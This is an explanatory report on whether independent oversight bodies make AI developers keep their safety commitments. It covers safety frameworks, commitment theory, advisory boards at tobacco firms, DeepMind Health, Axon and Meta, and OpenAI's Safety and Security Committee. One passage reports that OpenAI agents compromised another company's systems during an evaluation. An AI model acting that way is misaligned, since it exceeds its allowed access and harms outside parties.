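# Independent oversight bodies and whether AI developers keep their safety commitments

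## What it means to commit to an independent body

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which works through its laboratory Google DeepMind; and Meta. Since 2023 these developers have published safety commitments, which are promises to do something, or refrain from it, for the sake of safety. For example, a developer may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to hold it back until certain protections are in place. Several developers have also asked groups outside their own management to review their conduct, and governments have given similar work to public offices. These groups are called oversight bodies. Companies tend to call them independent, but they range from panels whose advice management may ignore to committees that can stop a release.

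### How a safety framework works

AI developers make their main commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

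A framework has four parts. The developer describes a capability threshold, which is an ability a model would need before the danger becomes serious, such as being able to help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It then tests whether new models have reached the threshold. If one has, the framework requires a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or protecting its files against theft. Finally, somebody decides whether the safeguard is good enough for the model to go ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this design "if-then commitments". According to the same report, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

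OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical case. It sets two thresholds for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. At the "High" level, a model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, a model creates an unprecedented danger, and the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends what to do, the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

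In September 2026 a model called Astra went through all four steps. OpenAI concluded from automated tests and expert assessments that Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). It strengthened the model's refusals, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. In one set of tests Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient and announced the release on 3 September (*Safety overview*, OpenAI, 2026). Outside testers took part, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the safeguards and judged whether they were enough. Two weeks before the announcement, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also revising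 the framework.

Other developers also keep the final decision for themselves, as OpenAI does. In METR's comparison, it belongs to executive officers at Microsoft, senior leadership at Amazon, the chief scientist at Cohere, and the board or its risk committee at Naver. Most frameworks also don't make it easy for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. xAI's did include a threshold that anyone with access could check, which required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. Wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" is far more common, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found it attached to steps as serious as pausing development. The paper scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.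 Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores measure only written commitments, and a developer may behave better or worse than its document.

### Who might hold a developer to its word

Three of the five main kinds of oversight body are advisory boards, board committees and trusts. An advisory board is a panel of outside experts invited by the company, and management can accept or reject their advice. A board committee consists of directors and gets its authority from the board's legal power over management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the main example. A trust holds a legal right in a company for a stated purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, has the right to elect directors.

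A contracted evaluator is an organisation that tests models or inspects safeguards under an agreement with the developer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A public authority gets its power from a statute, so a developer cannot end the oversight by ending a contract. The European Union's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services are public authorities that receive safety documents from developers.

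OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group belongs to none of these kinds, because its members are part of the management whose plans they review.

### The commitment problem

Giving people outside its management a say can make a company's promises more credible. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A promise carries little weight when everyone can see that the person making it will later want to break it, so people can benefit from being able to bind themselves. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. Announcing that limit persuades nobody. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all. That is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take the limit seriously. Schelling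 made the same point about a corporation's "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden but lets the corporation make promises that others will rely on.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied the problem in seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings used threats to obtain loans and repaid them when it suited them. A loan of just under £100,000 from 1617 went unpaid until 1628. A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to protect his reputation, but North and Weingast argue that this motive gives way when his survival is at stake, typically in an expensive war, because he then cares much less about future loans than about money now. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of his loans. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years, which they interpret as a sign that lenders had come to believe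 the government's promises to repay.

The reasoning fits in one line. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a promise, p the chance that somebody catches it, and L what it loses if caught. A company that weighs only its own expected gains and losses will break the promise when

G > p × L.

For a developer, G might be weeks of delay avoided and computing power saved. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. All the numbers in the table below are invented and only show how the inequality behaves.

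| Invented case | G | p | L | p × L | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company checks itself | 100 | 0.4 | 150 | 60 | broken |
| An outside evaluator has good access | 100 | 0.8 | 150 | 120 | kept |
| No evaluator, but a law doubles the loss | 100 | 0.4 | 300 | 120 | kept |
| Good evaluator, and a rival is about to launch | 130 | 0.8 | 150 | 120 | broken |

If a developer gains 100 (G) by breaking a commitment and loses 150 (L) if caught, breaking it is worthwhile only when the probability of being caught (p) is below 2/3. An evaluator helps by raising p, and a law helps by raising L. A veto takes the option away. If management cannot release a model without someone else's consent, it has no gain to weigh against the risk of being caught. This holds only as long as the veto holder is willing to use the veto and management cannot get around it.

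The English case suggests lowering G as another remedy. In return for its new powers, Parliament voted enough tax revenue to run the government, which removed much of the king's reason for cheating. A good part of a developer's G is probably the business it would lose to rivals while it waits, and a rule that bound all developers at once would reduce that loss.

The last row of the table is about durability, meaning whether a commitment still holds when the company has more to gain by breaking it. The evaluator and the penalty are unchanged in that row. North and Weingast's warring kings show that a commitment can also fail because someone under pressure gives less weight to future losses. If a company counts a future loss at only 80% of its value, the second row's 120 becomes 96, and the company no longer gains by keeping a promise it would have kept in quiet times.

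Vague wording lowers p, because catching a company requires both seeing what it did and showing that this was a breach. If an evaluator has an 80% chance of seeing the conduct, but the promise is so loosely worded that only half of what it sees clearly counts as a violation, p is 0.4, the same as in the first row. Legal enforcement has the same problem. California's Senate Bill 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

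The model treats a company as one calculating person, but the executive who gains from an early release may not be the one who bears the loss later. It counts only the company's own loss, so harm to the public enters L only if courts, customers or governments penalize the company for it. It also leaves out promises that fail through carelessness or slow reinterpretation, without anyone choosing to break them.

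Perhaps the largest omission is the staff. Some employees value the promise itself and would keep it even at a loss. They can refuse to do the work, resign or report a breach, and several frameworks give employees a channel for raising concerns. Their presence raises p and adds a penalty for breaking the promise that no contract specifies. Both effects depend on who works there at the time, which is a reason not to rest a long-lived promise on staff alone. On a related point, North and Weingast claim only that rulers will not always keep their word, not that they always cheat.

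### Five questions to put to any oversight body

An independent body's effect on whether developers keep their safety commitments depends on who appoints and pays it, what its mandate covers, what information it can see, what it can decide, and who can change its terms. Seventeenth-century England offers an example of each.

Independence depends first on appointment and pay. It means here that a reviewer can reach a conclusion the reviewed party dislikes without losing its position or income for it. The Stuart kings paid the judges and could dismiss them at will. They removed Chief Justices Coke and Crew for ruling against the Crown, and in time this produced a bench that mostly sided with the king. After 1688 judges had more independence, because they could lose their posts only through a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses of Parliament. Independence comes in degrees. An evaluator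 that depends on one developer for most of its contracts is less independent than one with many clients, even if both are equally honest.

An oversight body's mandate is the written terms that set what it may review and decide. A body with a mandate to review public releases has no say over a model that a developer uses only inside the company. Similarly, the common law courts often ruled against the English king, but their reasoning mattered little once he issued proclamations that moved the dispute elsewhere. The Star Chamber, a royal court that could reverse judgments against him, had the final word on his prerogative.

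A body's access to information limits how high p can be. Parliament gained the right to audit government spending after 1688. Without it, Parliament would have had to approve spending based on whatever the king's ministers chose to report. An AI evaluator may get anything from a finished summary to the company's internal records, so two evaluators with the same title can have very different chances of noticing a breach.

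An oversight body may have the power to advise on a release, delay it, or forbid it. A formal power can still have no effect if the body defers, meaning its members accept another party's judgment instead of making their own. A committee that approves whatever management recommends leaves the developer free to do as it likes, whatever powers its charter grants. Deferring can be reasonable, since company staff usually know the model far better than a part-time director does, but the inequality then applies again.

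A commitment also depends on who can change its terms. North and Weingast argue that rules a ruler can readily revise work quite differently from identical rules that he cannot. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own revision, as one would expect when knowledge of AI risks is changing so quickly. But a developer that can revise a commitment alone can drop it before acting against it, which leaves no violation for anyone to catch. The remaining deterrent is embarrassment over the change, which depends on people noticing it.

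### What would count as evidence

An oversight body has constrained a developer when the developer would have made a different decision without it. Meetings, published reports and good conduct by the developer do not establish this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents had compromised another company's systems during an evaluation, and it held back certain larger training runs until 28 August. The pause is evidence that the company will accept delay for safety, but OpenAI describes the decision as its own and mentions no oversight body.

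Better evidence would be a dated release plan, an objection from the body, and a release that came later than planned or in a different form. An objection alone is not enough. At the start of the seventeenth century, the common law courts declared the Crown's sale of monopolies illegal, but the Crown found ways to keep selling them. Retaliation against the body is also evidence, at least about whether it constrained the developer, since a king had little reason to dismiss a chief justice whose rulings did not hinder him.

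A veto can affect decisions even if nobody has used it. If managers expect a refusal, they may never make the proposal, and the body will have changed the outcome without any record in the minutes. North and Weingast had a similar problem, because nobody can observe the loans a king would have defaulted on, so they compared how lenders behaved before and after the rules changed. A comparable test for AI would compare a developer's conduct before and after it handed over a power, or compare developers that have such a body with those that do not. With so few companies, and so much else changing at the same time, these comparisons can only suggest an effect. Documents from a particular dispute, when they become public, will usually be stronger evidence.

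## Advisory boards set up by the companies they review

### The tobacco companies' scientists

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the American cigarette companies to open their files, so historians know a good deal about why the companies set up one early advisory board. On 4 January 1954 most of the large manufacturers signed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. Smokers were alarmed because researchers had recently produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. The companies said they believed their products were safe, and promised to treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business", to pay for research into smoking, and to appoint an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

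The tobacco companies chose the members of the Scientific Advisory Board and paid for its work through a joint organisation, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, whose scientific director had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. The board helped decide which outside researchers should receive grants. It had no say over what the companies sold or told their customers, and it did not review the findings of their own laboratories. The companies' lawyers could also bypass the board by commissioning "special projects", studies useful in court that did not need its approval.

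Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who decided the US government's racketeering case against the companies, found in 2006 that they had used the committee and its successor to keep up a false impression that the science was unsettled. Many of the grants paid for respectable research, though much of it had little bearing on whether cigarettes cause disease. The companies closed the organisation under their legal settlements of 1998. In 44 years the board had no power to make them change a product or withdraw a claim. It was still useful to them, because a company that is paying eminent scientists to study a question can point to that research when people call for immediate action. The Frank Statement made a promise about health and created the board, so a reader could easily have assumed that the board would make sure the companies kept the promise, but it dealt only with grants.

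### Reviewers at DeepMind Health and Google

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, gave the reviewers of its health business much better terms. DeepMind Health started in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff when test results pointed to acute kidney injury. The company recruited nine outsiders to examine its work. According to their second annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018), members signed no non-disclosure agreements, chose their own topics, and hired lawyers and security experts at the company's expense. DeepMind Health required only that they publish a report every year. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should do the same.

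DeepMind had more control than the reviewers over appointments. The first reviewers worked unpaid to mark their independence, and the company had no fixed procedure for choosing them. In 2018 the two sides agreed on a fee of £6,157 a year and on a committee of the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative to nominate new members. DeepMind's head of applied AI still made the final decision. The reviewers also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, which gave the company time to respond but no right to edit.

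The first report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), came out the day after the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that a London hospital trust had broken data protection law. The trust had given DeepMind the details of 1.6 million patients, according to Medical Device Network, to test an app. The panel recommended that DeepMind Health publish its future contracts with public bodies, with few or no redactions, and the company put its next agreements with hospitals on its website. The panel also criticised the company for doing little to involve patients and the public, and a year later reported that this had changed more than any other part of the company's work. The panel probably deserves some credit for these changes, but a regulator and the press were also pressing DeepMind over the hospital data, so nobody can say how much.

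In June 2018 the panel asked how long DeepMind Health's promises would last. It asked how far the company could resist if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. The law would still apply, but the reviewers asked of the promises that went further than the law, "could this all be ended?" They urged DeepMind Health to find ways to make its public commitments hold through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, welcomed their "robust challenges" on the company's behalf.

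Five months later, on 13 November, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. The panel ended with the move, Research Professional News reported. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel belonged to DeepMind Health "as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort. Google announced no plan to appoint a similar panel or to keep publishing the hospital contracts.

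The reviewers and the company may not have agreed about access either. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that the panel had "full access", but its chair, Julian Huppert, called it "broad". In 2019, according to Techzine, the Wall Street Journal reported disputes over what information the reviewers could get, whether their recommendations should bind, and how independent DeepMind was of Google. Even so, these reviewers could see and publish more than most advisory boards can. But they had no protection against a reorganisation, and Google did not have to overrule them because it moved the work to where they could no longer review it.

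On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, whom it had picked itself. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition, and would have had no power over any product. More than 2,000 employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* also attributed the cancellation to criticism of the choice of members. The episode suggests that a company's staff can have more influence over an advisory body than the body has over the company, but it is not evidence about whether advice works.

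### Axon and the armed drones

Axon, an American company, sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police forces. It created an AI Ethics Board of outside experts to advise on products that used artificial intelligence. The members could see products at an early stage and publish reports, but they knew that Axon was free to reject their advice. However, Barry Friedman, a law professor who chaired the board, told The Markup (2023) that the board's operating principles required Axon to consult it before announcing a plan such as the one for armed drones.

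For several years the advice had some effect. The *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) lists decisions that the departing members believed they had influenced. Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrawn a software tool for collecting data from social media, and supported legislation to control licence plate readers. The members had an interest in showing that their time had been well spent, but these are specific decisions by the company, and some of them cost it possible sales.

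In the spring of 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where they might otherwise have used a firearm, so a drone could have saved a life. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Because Axon might go ahead anyway, the members also set out the controls a responsible trial would need, and began to write a public report.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. It wanted to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, surround those places with live-streaming cameras, and activate the drones when an attack began. If the Taser failed, the drone could ram the attacker, according to Fortune (2022). Rick Smith, the chief executive, argued that "the only viable response to a mass shooter is another person with a gun"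 and that something better was needed. The board's members had pleaded with Axon to hold back, and Friedman said he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting them.

On 6 June nine members resigned. Most accounts say the board had 12 members, though Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gave 13. The nine wrote that they had always understood their role as advisory and that the company had rejected their advice before. This time they objected to the scale of the surveillance, which they had warned against for years, and to Axon's breach of its commitment to consult them. Axon stopped work on the drone as they left. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that Smith had told the Associated Press the week before that he was pressing ahead.

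Axon announced a plan, its advisory board objected, and the company changed course within days. That is about as close to proof of influence as an advisory board can offer. But the board's 8 to 4 vote did not produce the change, because Axon had known about it for weeks and announced a bigger plan anyway. Axon reversed itself only when most of the board publicly resigned amid a wider outcry, and the board could not use the threat of resignation again.

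Axon's later choices make the pause look less permanent. The Markup reported that by September 2023 the company had bought a maker of military drones. The purchase does not revive the school plan, but it gives Axon more of what it would need. Axon also returned to facial recognition, although the board had counted the company's earlier restraint among its successes. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list. Neither step broke a binding promise, because the board had never been able to obtain one.

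### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given its advisers more authority than any of these companies. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, created the Oversight Board in response to growing criticism in the United States (Fortune, 2025), and the Board began work in 2020. Its members come from many countries and include academics, journalists and former politicians. Meta chose the first co-chairs and selected the first members with them. Since then the Board has had the main role in choosing new members, and the trustees who manage its money confirm them. The trustees may remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they voted on a case.

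Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board decides whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, for example, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, which apply to billions of users. Meta must answer these recommendations within 60 days, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, but it can refuse them. The Board's mandate covers content moderation, so it has no say over when Meta releases an AI model or what safeguards the model needs.

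The board's binding power is therefore real but limited to very small matters. Meta gives up little by agreeing to obey rulings on individual posts, because one post is worth almost nothing to it. Policy changes can affect its costs, its advertisers and its relations with governments, and Meta has kept those decisions for itself.

Figures for how often Meta follows the Oversight Board's recommendations vary with who is counting and what they count. The Board has published figures in *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* and on its home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024, since updated). Meta gave its own figure in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. The last row below is calculated from the status list Meta published for the second half of 2025.

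| Source | Recommendations counted | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, annual report for 2024 | 317 | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does | 74% |
| Oversight Board, home page in September 2026 | more than 250 | Implemented or in progress | 60% |
| Meta, to the end of 2025 | 326 | Meta has committed to implement it or to explore whether it can | 80% |
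| Meta, status list for the second half of 2025 | 89 | Marked complete | 24% |

These rows are consistent with one another. The highest figure includes recommendations that Meta has only agreed to consider. The lowest comes from a list of 89, of which Meta marked 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and 2 closed to further updates. It probably understates Meta's overall record, because the list must leave out most of the 326 recommendations, including many that Meta had finished earlier. MediaPost reported that Meta had "implemented" about 75% of the Board's recommendations, close to the Board's 74%, but the Board had also counted work in progress and work Meta said it was doing anyway. None of the totals separates a small change to a notice from a change of policy, or shows what Meta would have done without the Board.

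Some of the changes are concrete improvements, though they required little of Meta. The company started labeling content made or altered with AI. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that it now tells more users when it has restricted their posts because a government claimed they broke local law. Over a year, the share of affected users it notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

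Meta's policy changes in January 2025 tested the Board on something the company cared about more. Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts. Meta also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports several changes, including that Meta dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and stopped scanning for "less severe" violations. Meta can ask the Board for an advisory opinion on a question like this, but it did not do so before the announcement.

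The Board replied in April 2025 with case rulings, 17 recommendations and a public complaint that Meta had acted "hastily". Meta did not bring back the American fact-checkers, but it did ask the Board for an opinion before taking Community Notes abroad, and Turner recorded that the Board had agreed to give one. The rebuke may have encouraged that request, though Meta had requested such opinions before. By September 2026 Meta was planning to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The German portal FinanzNachrichten (2026) reported that the Board saw advantages for free expression in the system but warned of risks.

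In 2026 Meta also handed more of its moderation to AI systems. On 4 June the Board recommended clearer explanations for users whose accounts Meta had disabled and human review of difficult appeals. In October it criticised Meta for mistakes involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil and called for more openness and consistency, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size, and that users now found it much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a mistake. Meta replied that its newest systems made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) noted that this figure came from internal tests that nobody outside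 had verified. The employees' account is also hard to check because they spoke anonymously.

The other pressure on the Board is financial, because Meta provides all of its funding. The money goes through a trust. *Securing Ongoing Funding for the Oversight Board* explains that Meta cannot take back what it has paid in, and that the trustees can spend it only on the Board. Meta contributed $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. A ruling that annoys the company therefore does not put this year's salaries at risk, but Meta still decides on the next contribution.

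In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut its funding for the year significantly, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. The sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. On 28 May the Board announced that it had secured enough money to operate through 2028. The new payment was $13 million, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, while Meta's 2024 commitment was at least $30 million a year for three years. The new payment is less than half of one year's funding at the earlier rate, though the Board's trust may hold other money. Board co-chair Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had also renewed its commitment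 to refer cases and answer questions.

Working for other companies would make the Oversight Board less dependent on Meta. The Board had taken steps towards this, but Meta had so far declined to move the process forward, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, a summary of reporting by Engadget.

### Whether advice can work without a veto

Defenders of advisory boards have a good case. A company is more likely to show its unfinished plans to people who cannot block them. Axon's departing members valued this access highly, because they learned what the makers of police technology were "thinking about producing" and could warn legislators in time. A board that can publish also makes a broken promise easier to notice and more damaging to the company. A veto would let part-time members overrule better-informed staff.

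The records of DeepMind Health, Axon and Meta support part of this. All three companies acted on advice when they had little to lose by following it. DeepMind Health published contracts, Meta improved its notices, and Axon gave up products that its ethics board considered dangerous. Some of those products had commercial value, so the advice did more than confirm what Axon already wanted. Advice may also have stopped ideas that don't appear in any count of recommendations, as a veto can without being used.

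An advisory board's only means of pressure is publicity, which works only through other people who can hurt the company. Axon sells to police forces that answer to city governments, and many of the people those governments represent disliked its plan to put weapons in schools. Meta faced a different audience in January 2025. CNA reported that many observers saw its changes as an attempt to ease conservative criticism and align with the incoming Trump administration. A rebuke from the Oversight Board may have done Meta little harm with that audience, and could even have helped. A board cannot choose which audience matters to the company, so the effect of publicity varies with politics.

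Publicity also does little to protect a board. DeepMind Health's reviewers publicly warned about a decision by the owners, and the owners' reorganisation ended the panel anyway. Meta's trust is a better design, because its money is safe once paid, and the Board has kept criticising Meta while negotiating over funds. Its members have not had to choose between their judgment and this year's budget, but they do have to think about funding for 2029.

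Timing is harder still for a board that advises an AI developer. Axon's school drone was only a proposal when the ethics board resigned, so stopping it meant dropping a plan and accepting some embarrassment. A developer about to release a finished model has already spent the money, and a rival may be days behind. If advisers object publicly after the release, the company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that users have already downloaded. To influence a release, advisers need to know about it in advance, and the company needs a reason to wait for them. Unlike any of these boards, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to delay a release.

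## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to delay a release

### From Altman's dismissal to an independent committee

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 it ran its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been candid with it. He returned within five days, after almost all of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Three of the four directors who had voted him out gave up their seats.

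The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run an AI laboratory without researchers. Employees can help hold a company to its promises, and here they had enough leverage to overturn their board's decision. The episode was not a clean test of safety oversight, because the directors gave Altman's lack of candour as their reason, not the danger of any model. Still, O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the divisions behind the dismissal drew wider attention to worries that OpenAI had strayed from its mission. Anyone who later joined an oversight committee at the company knew that the dismissal had been reversed.

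On 28 May 2024 a largely new board formed the first Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it: Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Altman, and Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board, and the announcement gave it no power to block anything. Because its members included the chief executive and his subordinates, it was as much a management working group as a check on management.

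In September the board changed the committee's members and powers. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an "independent Board oversight committee" without Altman or the other employees. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. He joined Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora and was the only director to vote for Altman's dismissal and keep his seat. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns. It had already reviewed the test results for a model called o1, though OpenAI did not say whether the committee had asked for any changes.

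Three months later OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left this committee with little to oversee. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. A coalition of advocates who had opposed the plan pointed out in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder. OpenAI could have set up a similar committee inside the new company, but it had not promised to.

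According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped the plan after "engagement and prompting" from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were involved because their offices supervise charities. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised version, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company. In return, OpenAI made written commitments, several of them about the Safety and Security Committee.

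### What the agreements let the committee review, require and halt

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the committee's powers in the most detail. The committee stays under the nonprofit and is responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls, "with respect to model development and deployment". Its mandate therefore covers models still in training or testing as well as finished ones.

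A contract between the nonprofit and the company must also give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The memorandum describes this right by reference to "current practice" before the restructuring and a board resolution of 15 September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, and has not explained which actions count as relating to safety and security.

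The committee's strongest power is to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's risk thresholds would permit a release. For example, if OpenAI's tests put a new model below the "High" level in its safety framework, the framework requires no special protection, but the committee can still block the model's release. It does not have to show that management broke a rule.

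The agreements also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh shareholders' returns as well, but the memorandum excludes all other considerations, including "the pecuniary interests of stockholders." The rule binds both the committee's members and the company's own board. If a month's delay would cost OpenAI $3 billion in sales (an invented figure), directors would have to disregard that loss. The rule therefore requires them to ignore much of G, the gain from breaking a promise in the earlier inequality.

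A director can still favor an early release for commercial reasons if they sincerely believe that it serves humanity because the income pays for research or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. But the director has to defend the release as serving the mission, and an attorney general can dispute that defense. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that the company must publish, limits the argument about rivals. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain noted, however, that this promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

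The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives any safety information that the company's board receives. The company must also provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

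These terms are harder to change than they were in 2024, but change is still possible. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission or in who controls it. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, but he can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The nonprofit's power to choose the company's directors depends on a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board can give up.

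Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Their main effect was to make those powers harder to remove quietly. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a stronger claim in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying that the concessions his office had secured ensured "safety will be prioritized". The agreements give the committee the power to put safety first, but they don't guarantee that it will use that power. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

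### Two delays, with no names or dates

In November 2025, days after the agreements, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release. Kolter confirmed that it could request delays but declined to say whether it had, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter answered six months later, under oath, at the May 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued over its move towards a conventional for-profit company. Advocates from the same coalition quoted the transcript in a compliance review, Not For Private Gain (2026). Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

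Kolter's sworn testimony is better evidence than most oversight bodies can offer, because it includes a number and describes decisions about releases, which none of the advisory boards could control. Management apparently changed its plans because the committee asked. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, in a case where OpenAI had an interest in showing that its nonprofit still exercised control.

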